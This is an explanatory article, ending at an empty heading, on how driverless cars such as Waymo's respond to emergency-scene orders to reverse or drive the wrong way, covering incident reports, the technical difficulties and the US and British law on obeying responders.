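# Driverless cars at emergency scenes: reversing for fire trucks and driving the wrong way on highways when told to

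## What does it mean to tell a driverless car to break a traffic rule?

In a driverless car, hardware and software together called the automated driving system do all of the driving, and nobody sits ready to take the wheel. Companies run these cars mostly as taxis. The best-known American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars were in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

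Driverless cars normally keep to their lanes, obey signals and follow the direction of traffic. At a fire or a crash, a police officer or firefighter may tell drivers to do otherwise, such as reversing, turning around in a blocked street, or driving the wrong way along a closed highway back to the last exit. A human driver usually understands within seconds. Most of the public evidence on how driverless cars respond concerns Waymo in the United States in 2025 and 2026. Earlier evidence comes from San Francisco in 2023, when Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, both operated there.

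### Who gives the orders

"Responder" here means police officers, firefighters, paramedics and other officials working at an emergency scene. At a fire, firefighters place the engines and ladder trucks and run the hose while other responders hold back traffic. In San Francisco, police officers and the transport agency's parking control officers control the traffic. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides that city officials showed to California's taxi regulator, describes their work as essential to the fire department. The same officers direct cars by hand when signals lose power, storms bring down trees or motorcades pass. Directing traffic by hand, voice or light is called manual traffic control, and it overrides signals and signs.

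The orders contradict the signs because the city put up the signs for normal traffic. At a fire, an engine takes up one lane, a charged hose across the road closes it to vehicles, and a ladder truck needs a particular spot in front of the building. A driver already on the block may then have no lawful way forward and have to back up to the corner to get out.

Sometimes the emergency vehicle itself travels against the lane's direction. According to San Francisco Fire Department incident reports (2023), Engine 18 was leaving a crash on 12 June 2023 by reversing west in the eastbound lanes of Lincoln Way, which police had closed. Two firefighters guided it from behind, and an officer held back the westbound traffic. The human drivers stopped, but a Cruise car kept coming towards the officer. One of the firefighters guiding the engine turned to deal with the car, and the engine backed into a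 parked car.

### Five manoeuvres, from easy to hard

A non-standard manoeuvre is a movement that traffic rules normally forbid or a car normally avoids, made because a responder or the scene requires it. Five of them come up often.

| Manoeuvre | What it goes against | What has to be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Backing up a few metres | Limits on reversing in a traffic lane | No person, hose or vehicle close behind |
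| Multi-point turn | Lane direction, and local bans on turning in the street | Room on both sides, and traffic at a halt both ways |
| Driving on the shoulder | The rule that keeps the shoulder for breakdowns and emergency vehicles | A wide, unbroken, empty strip with nobody on foot |
| Leaving by an entrance ramp | The ramp's one-way direction | A closure at the far end of the ramp, perhaps out of sight |
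| Driving the wrong way to the last exit | The one-way direction of the whole carriageway | A closure of the entire stretch that lasts until the final car is off |

The ranking is rough, since reversing badly in a crowd can be worse than driving a short distance the wrong way down an empty ramp. But further down the table, the car must travel farther against the rules, and its safety depends more on conditions its sensors cannot detect. A car backing up can observe nearly everything that matters, while a car driving the wrong way on a highway depends on somebody having closed the road a mile ahead.

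Driverless cars in San Francisco had trouble even with reversing, the easiest manoeuvre. In the earliest case in the fire department's file, on 5 April 2022, a Cruise car came up the opposite lane and stopped beside a parked garbage truck. A fire engine on its way to a working fire could not pass until the garbage driver ran back and moved his truck. On 9 May 2023, a ladder truck was trying to back into its station when a Waymo pulled up behind it, and Waymo's attendant told the crew over the car's intercom that he could not reverse it. On 24 June, in a narrow street, Waymo's staff again could not back a car up remotely, and the engine facing it had to reverse out to reach an unconscious patient. Cruise's staff did manage to back cars up on 20 April, which took roughly eight to ten minutes, and on 11 August, which took roughly five.

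On 30 May 2023, a battalion chief told Waymo's representative to move a car standing near a building alarm, and the representative answered that only a human on the spot could do so. The car then rolled forward about five feet, reversed to the end of the block and made a three-point turn. The whole incident took about six minutes. So the software of 2023 could reverse and turn round in a street, but the chief had no dependable way of getting it to do so when he asked.

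### How the car finds its way

An automated driving system repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and software turns the data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian" or "truck". The system then predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds. It plans the car's path by generating possible paths, scoring them for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress, and choosing one. The steering, brakes and motor carry out the first moment of that path before the cycle repeats.

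Many systems, including Waymo's, also use a detailed map that the company has made beforehand, showing lanes and their directions, stop lines, signals and kerbs. The map makes finding a route much easier, because the system can search along lanes in their direction of travel. That search would never produce a wrong-way path, which is one reason a wrong-way order is awkward. It is also harder to predict what other cars at the scene will do, because they have stopped following lanes too.

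The first step can go wrong. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the software builds its picture of the world from incomplete and noisy data, and that machine learning performs badly on things that were rare in training. If the training data include too few people in yellow clothes, the software may fail to recognise a worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It may classify emergency tape as harmless plastic. Something like this seems to have happened on 21 March 2023, when two Cruise cars drove through the fire department's caution tape on Clay Street and caught a fallen trolley wire on their roofs. The crew had Cruise employees take the controls and back the cars half a block downhill to get the wire off.

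A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. A company might limit its cars to mapped city streets and keep them out of heavy snow. An emergency can put a street outside the domain while the car is on it, even if the map and the weather haven't changed. A human driver notices that conditions have become unsuitable. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless system has to notice this by itself, and that noticing is harder than stopping safely afterwards.

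### Why the car stops, and when that is the wrong thing to do

When the system cannot or should not continue its trip, it brings the car to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Ideally the car stops at the kerb or in a parking space, but it can also stop in the middle of a traffic lane.

Stopping is a sensible default. A stationary car cannot run anybody over, other drivers can generally see it and go round, and a remote employee has time to look at the camera images. If the software has misread the scene, standing still is usually the least harmful mistake. But this reasoning assumes that where the car stops matters little to anyone else. At a fire, the car may be standing in the one place that emergency crews need clear, and Koopman and Widen treat the robotaxi immobilised in front of an emergency vehicle as the standard example of a safety measure that moves the danger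 onto other people.

San Francisco's firefighters described two incidents in which a driverless car cleared the way only after the emergency vehicle had given way to it. On 14 July 2023 a ladder truck arrived at an occupied apartment building with fire coming out of a top-floor window. A Cruise car stood in the street with its hazard lights on, blocking both places from which the crew could have raised the ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then moved the truck to the far side of the street, and the Cruise car drove away. On 4 May a driverless car stopped in front of Station 36 as an engine was leaving for a call, and it stayed until the engine had backed into its bay.

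Some crews tried to get stopped driverless cars moving by switching off their own warning lights. One did so on Interstate 280 on 15 June 2023, after a Waymo stopped on the freeway as the engine approached. At a crash on 6 August, a police officer turned off the lights of the patrol car shielding the scene and moved it so that a Cruise car could complete its turn. This did not always work. On 11 August, a crew switched off the lights behind a stopped Cruise car, but the car did not move, and the truck drove over a row of construction cones to get past.

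### Help from outside the car

People can intervene in three ways. In remote assistance, a distant employee advises the system or confirms something for it, such as a lane closure, while the car's software keeps driving. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates directly. In manual takeover, someone at the scene gets in and drives.

What a responder can reasonably ask for depends on whether the remote worker can drive the car or only assist it. An assistant who can only answer the software's queries or suggest a path may be unable to back the car up if the software finds no acceptable way to do it. But remote assistance and remote driving look alike from the street. After an encounter on 26 April 2023, a firefighter wrote that Cruise had "remotely taken over" a car and guided it past the engines, which could describe either one.

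Manual takeover was no more predictable that year. On 29 April a Waymo representative refused to let a firefighter move a car blocking a narrow street and said a technician had to come. On 5 August firefighters at a burning car got into a Waymo that had stopped between the fire and their engine, put it into manual mode and drove it away.

All three take longer than a hand signal. Nicholson and colleagues add that an officer directing a whole intersection cannot safely leave to discuss one vehicle with a remote adviser. They wanted the cars to respond directly to the officer. Waymo (2024) later listed features it had developed, including real-time response to responders' hand signals and secure procedures for disengaging the system manually.

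### What San Francisco counted in 2023

Mission Local (2023) found that by 8 August 2023 the fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its crews or equipment. The number later rose to 74, according to Koopman and Widen. Nicholson and colleagues wrote that people had reported almost 600 incidents of every kind to the city since driverless operation began, which they considered "likely a fraction" of the real total. Neither company disclosed how often its cars had impeded responders.

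These numbers show that the problem was real and recurrent, but they are a poor guide to how common it was or how fast it grew. Mission Local dates the great majority of the 55 reports to the period after the start of May, when the companies were expanding. But in late April a senior officer had written that many incidents were going unreported and had told battalion chiefs to make sure that crews filed reports. The increase could therefore reflect more cars, more diligent reporting, or both. Counting forms can also overstate the number of events, because some events appear twice after supervisors sent reports back to be resubmitted on the correct form.

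The reports also mix different faults. Some cars ran over hoses when they should have stopped, while others blocked stations and needed to move. A non-standard manoeuvre would have helped only in the second kind of case. A report also doesn't establish what happened. An allegation that Cruise cars had delayed help to a dying man on 14 August 2023 spread widely, but the department stated a month later that driverless cars had not interfered, according to an editor's note to Strong Towns' *San Francisco’s “Robo-Taxis” Are Causing More Than Headaches*. Koopman and Widen found no incident that had definitely harmed anyone. They were concerned about delay and distraction from the emergency.

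### The complaints of March 2026

In March 2026 officials from San Francisco and Austin took their complaints to a private meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. WIRED reported on the meeting in April, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* relays its account. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said she was seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon". Officials complained that the cars froze in front of responders and that reaching a Waymo employee could take up to three minutes. They said somebody had once waited 53 minutes on the company's emergency line.

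Two recent events lay behind this. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stranded more than a thousand Waymos, about 60 of which had to be moved by hand. Then a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting that killed three people and injured 14. Jalopnik places the shooting in San Francisco, but Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, places it in Austin, where a police officer got into the car and drove it out of the way.

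According to Jalopnik's short account, Waymo replied that it had approached San Francisco officials about clearer lines of communication. That addresses the waiting times but not the freezing. Waymo can also point to its training programme, which it says has reached more than 35,000 responders at over 150 agencies, and to data in which its cars cause far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers do. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) sets that data beside the disruptions. Both of Waymo's claims and the officials' complaint can be true, since crash statistics don't include a stationary car that holds up an ambulance. NHTSA's administrator sided with the officials in a letter to the industry that July, which Axios describes in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*.

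It is harder to say whether the cars got worse. In 2023 Cruise and Waymo together had hundreds of cars in San Francisco, according to a news story on the website of the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2023), while the power cut alone later stranded more than a thousand. With that many more cars on the street, responders would meet more frozen ones even if each car handled emergencies somewhat better than before. To tell whether the cars got worse, one would need to know how many emergency scenes they encountered in each period and how many of those encounters went wrong.

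## Must a driverless car obey a police officer or firefighter?

A human driver who deliberately ignores a police officer's directions commits an offence in California, Texas and Britain. Lawmakers wrote these three laws with human drivers in mind, and none of them mentions reversing or driving the wrong way. Newer rules place duties on the company that runs the driverless car. Since July 2026, a company in California has had to answer responders within 30 seconds and employ remote staff who can stop the car or get it moved. On the most natural reading, the rules do not require the car's software to be able to carry out every order by itself.

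### What the statutes require of drivers

Section 2800 of California's Vehicle Code makes it unlawful to wilfully disobey a lawful order, signal or direction from a uniformed peace officer performing duties under the code. *The Objectives of Traffic Direction* (2019), a California Highway Patrol guide for its officers, reprints that section and cites section 2410 as the source of the patrol's power to direct traffic. Section 2410 lets patrol officers direct traffic "as conditions may require notwithstanding the provisions of this code" in a fire or other emergency, or to keep traffic moving safely. So a patrol officer's direction overrides the code's ordinary rules, including those on lane direction and reversing, although section 2410 mentions neither.

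Only the highway patrol has that power. Cities can give their own police a similar power. For example, *Chapter 10.08* of one municipal code lets officers set aside the traffic laws in a fire or other emergency.

Firefighters have a narrower power. Under *Cal. Veh. Code § 2801*, drivers must obey a fire department member who wears the badge or insignia and is protecting the department's personnel and equipment. That description fits a firefighter waving a car back from a hose better than one sending a line of cars back down a highway to clear a jam. Section 2801 also has no equivalent of the "notwithstanding" clause, so a firefighter's authority to order a driver to break a traffic rule has to be inferred. The inference is reasonable, since a power to protect crews would be of little use if it didn't cover such orders.

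Neither section gives paramedics the power to direct traffic, unless they also belong to a fire department. But under section 148 of the Penal Code, anyone who wilfully delays or obstructs an emergency medical technician or any public officer risks a fine of up to $1,000 and up to a year in county jail.

Texas has a similar duty but a different list of people to obey. Section 542.501 of its Transportation Code prohibits anyone from wilfully disobeying a police officer's lawful order or direction (Justia, *Obedience Required to Police Officers, School Crossing Guards, and Escort Flaggers*, 2021). The section also lists certain school crossing guards and the flaggers who escort oversize loads (FindLaw, *Obedience Required to Police Officers, School Crossing Guards, and Escort Flaggers*, 2024). It does not list firefighters, so their authority to order a Texas driver to reverse would have to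 come from the code's definition of a police officer or from some other law.

Texas's section 542.501 has no general override like California's section 2410, but some individual Texas rules contain their own exception for police directions. For example, a driver approaching a stopped emergency vehicle must leave the nearest lane "unless otherwise directed by a police officer", according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Passing Certain Vehicles*. Where a rule has no such exception, a driver has to assume that an officer's order to break it is lawful. Most drivers would, and an officer seems very unlikely to ticket them for it.

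Britain's duty to obey covers fewer kinds of order. Under section 35 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, drivers commit an offence if they neglect or refuse to stop, or to "proceed in, or keep to, a particular line of traffic", when a constable regulating traffic tells them to. The Act, as amended, gives the same power to traffic officers, the uniformed staff who patrol major roads. Joining a queue of cars that police are leading back along a closed motorway could count as keeping to a line of traffic, but reversing alone out of a side street hardly could. Section 35 doesn't give firefighters this power, though a driver who ignored one might still commit a different offence, such as obstruction.

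### Who is the driver when the seat is empty?

All of these offences assume that somebody is driving. *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), a state law on driverless cars included in AGORA's database of AI legislation, partly addresses this problem. It defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". For a robotaxi, that is most naturally the company, though it could arguably be a passenger who presses a button to start the ride. The definition applies only to the part of the code on autonomous vehicles, so it does not settle who has broken section 2800, which is in another part.

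The word "wilfully" is harder to apply to a driverless car. If software fails to notice an officer's raised hand, nobody has wilfully refused an order, but a remote employee who understood the order and declined to act on it might have. Britain's wording is easier to satisfy because neglect is enough, but the offence still requires "a person driving or propelling a vehicle", and section 35 by itself does not identify that person in an empty car.

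Police usually enforce traffic law by ticketing the driver, but a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Shortly before California's new rules took effect, the Miami Herald (2026) wrote that driverless cars had broken traffic rules and "gotten away with it". An earlier draft of the bill, summarised in LegiScan's *CA AB1777*, would have had police cite the manufacturer. The legislature instead created a new document, the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance.

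In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can write a notice stating the alleged violation, the time and place, and the licence plate. The officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration papers, hands it to a company employee who comes to the scene, or sends it to the company. The company must then pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits that driverless cars need.

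A notice alerts the regulator that decides whether the whole fleet may operate. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can then demand sensor data and audio and video of the encounter. It can also reduce the company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car. This suits driverless cars better than ticketing one car for one violation, because the cars in a fleet generally run the same software and a fault in one is likely to exist in the rest.

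But the notice is weaker than a ticket in other ways. AB 1777 attaches no fine to it and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. In its April 2026 announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the DMV described the process as letting police "cite" companies, which makes the notice sound more like a ticket than it is.

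Critics quoted by the trucking magazine Land Line objected that AB 1777 did not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one. The California DMV may now restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that misses the reporting deadline, according to its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The department still has discretion over how many notices, and for what kinds of violation, will lead it to restrict a fleet.

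Only a peace officer who saw the violation can issue a notice. If a car ignores a fire captain's order, the captain needs a police officer who saw it happen. Otherwise the captain is left with the kind of internal report that San Francisco's crews were already writing in 2023.

### What California has required since July 2026

AB 1777 also requires a company to staff a dedicated emergency phone line for responders whenever one of its driverless cars is on a public road. Each car must have a two-way voice device so that a responder standing beside it can talk to a remote employee. That employee must have "situational awareness", which AB 1777 does not define but which presumably means knowing where the car is and what surrounds it.

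The remote employee must be able to immobilise the car, let a responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. If the car has an override system that lets someone at the scene take control, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. The DMV may not renew a permit or expand the conditions it covers until the company certifies that it meets these requirements.

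Some of these duties come with deadlines:

| What the company must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Answer a responder's call to the emergency line | 30 seconds |
| Connect a responder who uses the car's voice device | 30 seconds |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area | 2 minutes |
| Pass a notice of noncompliance to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority review |
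| Move the car after a responder asks | No limit in AB 1777 |

The legislature set the 30-second limit in 2024, but it was not yet in force when San Francisco and Austin officials complained in March 2026 about long waits to reach Waymo. The limit should make such waits rarer in California, but even after an employee answers, a car could still block a fire engine for ten minutes while the employee tries to get it to reverse.

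AB 1777 also lets more people give instructions, because its term "emergency response official" covers dispatchers and first responders as well as police. A paramedic who has no power under section 2800 or 2801 to direct a human driver can therefore ask a robotaxi company's remote employee to move a car, and the company must have someone able to respond.

Heavy trucks come under different rules. A driverless commercial truck of 10,001 pounds or more does not need the voice device or the responder override, though its company must still staff the phone line. But the DMV's deployment rules impose a more direct duty to obey for trucks than for cars. If conditions on a truck's approved route require a detour, its remote staff "shall follow direction given by first responders" or traffic controllers. If the detour conflicts with height, length or weight limits, the company must ensure that the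 truck can park legally while someone checks that it can safely go that way. The corresponding provision for cars requires the company to have staff with certain abilities, but does not require the staff to use them whenever a responder asks.

Companies must also report their mileage and every immobilised vehicle to the DMV each quarter. These reports should give a better count of stranded cars than San Francisco had in 2023, but they will not show how many emergency scenes the cars passed through without trouble.

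### Texas's new licences and plans

Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. New regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of driverless fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (21 June 2026).

The state can revoke a company's licence, much as California can revoke its permit. To write a plan, a company has to work out in advance whom a responder should call and how to move or disable the car. How useful the plan is depends on what the company has to promise. If firefighters must call a number and wait for a technician, the company will have met the requirement to have a plan, but the car won't leave the street any sooner.

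### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

In a letter to the developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026, the federal regulator, NHTSA (2026), reported "a clear pattern" over several months of driverless cars interfering with police and other responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

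The administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a design that cannot cope with a situation it will encounter, even though nothing has broken. He added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Developers can easily put off fixing an edge case, an unusual situation at the limits of what a system can handle, but NHTSA's wording makes that harder. A city has fires and crashes every day, so a company with hundreds of cars there should expect them to encounter some.

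NHTSA's request was less definite. The agency told developers to put resources into the problem immediately and promised to schedule meetings with them by the end of July to hear their solutions, but it set no deadline for a written answer or a working fix. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that the agency's letter named no company, contained no performance standard and did not have the force of a rule. NHTSA did warn in the letter that it would use its enforcement powers against developers that fail to deal with significant safety problems.

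NHTSA also concentrated on cars that fail to notice an emergency or get in its way, and did not mention officers' hand signals or orders to reverse. A company could fix every problem NHTSA listed, so that its cars always recognised and avoided fire scenes, and still have cars that could not back up when a scene formed around them.

On 30 July, Fischer reports, NHTSA took a first public step by opening a docket (a file for comments and evidence) on emergency responders, remote assistance and related subjects, though it did not give an account of the meetings. The docket will inform the first update of federal guidance on automated vehicles since 2017, which the agency had already begun drafting, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Guidance generally doesn't bind companies. The same package gave Zoox, another robotaxi company, permission to deploy up to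 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. So the number of driverless cars encountering responders may well grow before any federal standard sets out how the cars must behave.

### The Mullin bill and San Francisco's proposed fee

Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, wants to turn NHTSA's request into law. According to Fischer's summary, his AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would require companies across the United States to run an emergency hotline with a 30-second response standard, starting within 90 days of enactment. They would also have to give every responder agency in their area a guide to the vehicle and obey orders to keep out of an emergency zone.

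The bill would also require NHTSA, within two years, to set minimum standards for how driverless cars must support responders' work. Violating any of these duties would carry civil penalties. The standards could matter more than the hotline, because NHTSA could use them to specify movements that a car must be able to make, which California has not done. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief support the bill. When Fischer wrote on 31 July 2026, Mullin had introduced it but Congress had not passed it. She thought lawmakers might include parts of it in a larger transport bill that autumn.

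In a letter to Congress on 22 July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, so that companies would not have to follow different rules in different states. Depending on how Congress wrote it, the programme could displace California's rules for the companies that joined.

San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan is working on a charge for companies whose driverless cars impede an emergency response or cause a false emergency report. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) calls it a fine, but Chan described it as a "cost recovery fee". A fine can be large enough to change a company's behaviour, whereas a fee of this kind normally covers what the incident cost the city, which may not be much if a fire engine is delayed by five minutes. On 11 July 2026 the city attorney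 was still drafting the legislation. Chan's office expected the Board of Supervisors to receive it in the following months and hoped it would take effect before the end of the year.

ABC7's report includes no response from the companies. Mayor Daniel Lurie said they "need to do better" but that he had seen improvements over the last couple of years. Mariano Elias of the fire department said the department had 31 internal documents about such incidents. He didn't say what period they covered, so the figure can't be compared with the 74 reports from 2023.

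### Does a duty to obey include a duty to be able?

Suppose an officer tells a robotaxi to back up to the corner, but its software cannot do that, so the car stays where it is. A remote employee answers within 20 seconds, and a technician arrives half an hour later and drives the car away. Has the company done what the law requires?

There is a good case that a company complies with the law even when its car can't carry out an officer's order. California and Texas punish wilful disobedience, and a human driver who stays put because the reverse gear has failed is not wilfully disobeying. AB 1777 also lists three abilities for the remote employee, joined by "or", so read literally it requires only one. The DMV's deployment rules even require a company to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their operational design domain. If an officer orders a car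 onto a road outside that domain, the company has already certified that the car can't drive itself there.

Under the literal reading, though, a company could comply by being able only to immobilise its cars, which wouldn't help a crew whose way is blocked by a stationary one. Elias told ABC7 that fire engines end up "nose to nose" with Waymos that detect the siren and stop. The legislature was plainly trying to help in such cases, since the same part of AB 1777 requires companies to let police and firefighters use any override to move the car "as necessary to address the emergency".

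The comparison with a broken gear is also weak, because a breakdown is bad luck, while a company chooses to put a fleet on the road without a dependable way to reverse on request. San Francisco's incident reports had shown by 2023 that responders would make such requests. The company must also certify that its system is designed to follow the traffic laws that apply to driving within its domain. It would be strange to exclude the duties to obey police and firefighters from those laws, since they are in the same Vehicle Code.

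The most defensible reading is that a company must have a working way to get its car moved when a responder asks, but may choose the method. A remote employee can direct the software, or a firefighter can get in and drive. The DMV's rules also allow cars without a steering wheel and pedals. A firefighter may be unable to drive one of these, so what the remote employee can do matters much more.

This reading does not extend to every lawful order. A highway patrol officer can lawfully send human drivers the wrong way to the last exit, but AB 1777 does not clearly require companies to build cars that will do the same. One reason not to require this yet is that a car able to follow any order could also follow a mistaken or fake one, and acting on one would do far more harm on a highway than in a blocked side street. It would make more sense to start by requiring cars to follow common, low-risk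 orders, such as backing up a few metres.

California's AB 1777 does not list the manoeuvres a driverless car must be able to make or limit how long a responder may have to wait for one. It also has no rule for what a remote employee should do when an officer orders the car to reverse and the rear camera shows a child behind it, or when a firefighter and a police officer want it to go in opposite directions. If the car follows an officer's order and hits someone, AB 1777 has no rule for dividing the blame between the company and the city that employs the officer.

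## Why is backing up for a fire truck difficult?

Driverless cars reverse every day, but reversing for a fire truck is harder. IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* describes a San Francisco parking lot where, in August 2024, a webcam showed Waymos backing into spaces through the night. When a fire truck approaches, the car has often already stopped, as drivers should for a siren. Its software must detect that the car is now blocking the truck and work out where the truck has to go. It must also check the road behind the car, which firefighters, hoses and other vehicles can enter at any moment.

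### Noticing that the car is the obstacle

Driverless cars routinely detect sirens and flashing lights, slow down and yield to emergency vehicles. Waymo (2023) put the rate at about one encounter per 100 miles, or hundreds a day across its fleet. Usually the emergency vehicle passes and the car continues its trip.

Sometimes a fire truck can't get past a driverless car. If the software keeps the car still until the truck has gone by, while the truck's driver waits for the car to move, both will stay there until somebody intervenes. The "nose to nose" meetings with Waymos that San Francisco's fire department described to ABC7 fit this pattern.

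Software could test for such a deadlock by comparing the free width beside the car with the width of a fire engine, roughly 2.5 metres plus mirrors. If the gap is too narrow and an engine with flashing lights has stood close by for several seconds, the car is probably in its way. But an engine that has reached its fire also stands still with its lights on, and a car reversing there would endanger the crew walking about in the road. To tell the two scenes apart, the software would need further clues, such as the engine creeping forward, its driver sounding the horn, or its crew staying in the cab.

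How long the car should wait before backing up is a compromise. A fire engine that has been stopped for two seconds may only have paused, but waiting thirty seconds would delay the crew as long as a Cruise car delayed a ladder truck outside a burning apartment building in July 2023.

### Working out where the truck has to go

A fire engine may swing across the road into a driveway, back into its station or stop below a particular window. A long truck also needs more than its own width to turn, because its rear wheels cut inside the path of the front ones. A car that pulls over to the kerb for a siren may therefore block the driveway the engine needs.

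On 14 September 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin blocked an Austin Fire Department engine that was trying to pull into a hotel's driveway with its lights flashing, according to a short item on AutoSpies, a car news site. A hotel guest, David Munoz, filmed the encounter. AutoSpies calls it slow but doesn't say how long it lasted, and quotes neither Waymo nor the fire department. The car may have failed to detect the engine, stopped for it in the wrong place, or looked for a way out and found none. Better siren detection would fix only the first of these problems.

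A responder can show the car where to go by pointing, or can tell a remote employee to send it back to the corner. Without such help, the software could choose the position that leaves the most room for the truck, whichever way the truck turns. On a narrow street, that usually means backing up the way the car came, to the first gap or side road.

### Checking for people, hoses and queued cars

A sensor on the roof cannot see the ground just behind the bumper, so the car needs others lower down. These have to detect objects that hardly matter in ordinary traffic, such as fire hoses. An empty hose lies almost flat on the road, but it becomes round and hard once firefighters fill it with water, and a car that could have driven over it a minute earlier may get stuck.

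At a city hearing in April 2026, covered by The Austin Chronicle, Battalion Chief Matt Holmes of the Austin Fire Department said that in October 2025 a Waymo drove into the scene of a fire, reversed over a hose and was still stuck there once water under pressure had filled it. He said this compromised the firefighters' tactics and safety. His account doesn't explain why the car reversed, but it is a good reason not to treat reversing as harmless. Software should treat even a flat hose as a barrier, because it may later fill with water.

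People are harder to deal with than hoses because they move. Firefighters crouch over couplings, carry bulky equipment and step out from between vehicles, sometimes in smoke. A detector that recognises an upright pedestrian immediately may take longer to recognise someone crouching.

Cars behind can also block the way. Drivers close up when traffic stops, so a car that had ten metres of free road behind it on arrival may have two by the time a firefighter asks it to move. The last car in the queue has to back up first, then the one in front of it. A human driver can lean out and ask the person behind for room, but a robotaxi has only its reversing lights and whatever sounds the company has given it.

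If the cars behind are also robotaxis, they may react badly to one another. Waymo programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them. IBTimes UK reports that this made cars in the San Francisco lot honk at each other from as early as 4 am, far more often than Waymo had expected, and that the company changed the software. In a big enough jam, a car has no room to back up. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymos blocked intersections in San Francisco and left some people stuck behind them for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times.

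### A five-metre reverse in numbers

The car should back up just far enough to clear the truck's path with some margin, because it must check every extra metre. Suppose five metres, about one car length, is enough. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not describe any company's car.

At 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, five metres takes five seconds, plus about one more for gentle acceleration and braking, so about six seconds in all. Now suppose that something appears behind the car, that the software needs 0.3 seconds to react, and that the brakes then slow the car by 2 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

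speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 1 × 0.3 + 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.55 metres

If a firefighter steps out one metre behind the bumper and stands still, the car stops 45 centimetres short of her. If she steps out 40 centimetres behind it, the car hits her at nearly 0.8 metres per second. That impact may only push a standing adult, but it could knock over someone kneeling at a hose.

If she is walking towards the car, perhaps looking back at the fire, she uses up part of the gap herself. The car takes 0.8 seconds to stop, and at 1.4 metres per second she covers 1.12 metres in that time. The software must therefore detect her at least 1.67 metres away if the car is to be stationary before they meet. The same sums at other speeds give:

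| Reversing speed | Time to back up 5 m | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed if a firefighter walks towards the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 10.5 s | 0.21 m | 0.98 m |
| 1 m/s | 6 s | 0.55 m | 1.67 m |
| 2 m/s | 4.5 s | 1.60 m | 3.42 m |

Reversing at 2 metres per second instead of 1 saves a second and a half but nearly triples the stopping distance, which is not worth the added risk near people on foot. The software's reaction time matters as much as the car's speed. If the software needs a full second to recognise a crouching firefighter, the stopping distance at 1 metre per second rises from 0.55 to 1.25 metres, and stronger brakes could shorten that only a little.

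The car also needs enough time to reverse without anyone crossing behind it. If people cross at random, on average once every ten seconds, the chance that nobody crosses during a six-second reverse is about 55 per cent. If they cross every five seconds on average, it falls to about 30 per cent. A cautious car at a busy scene would keep stopping and starting, and the crew might reasonably think it was broken. Having one firefighter hold people back would help more than improving the car's planning software.

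### Signalling, stopping and staying put

A firefighter who asks a driverless car to back up needs to know when it is about to move. If the car gives no sign, she may walk up to the window or around the back, which puts her in its path. Waymo said in 2023 that it had introduced spoken alerts outside the car, including one telling pedestrians that they are standing in its planned path. A crew may not be able to hear a recorded voice over a diesel engine and a siren.

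People nearby also need to understand why the car is moving. On 7 January 2026, a Waymo drove onto light rail tracks in Phoenix, and its passenger got out as trains approached from both directions. The car then reversed along the tracks, and onlookers were unsure what it was trying to do, according to IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks*. Reversing may well have been right, but it is harder for bystanders to keep clear of a car when they can't predict its next movement.

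After the car backs up, keeping it there is harder than stopping it, because the road ahead is now empty and the software normally drives on when the road is empty. Unless something cancels or suspends the original route, the car may drive forward into the space it just cleared for the fire truck.

### Why a half-finished turn is worse

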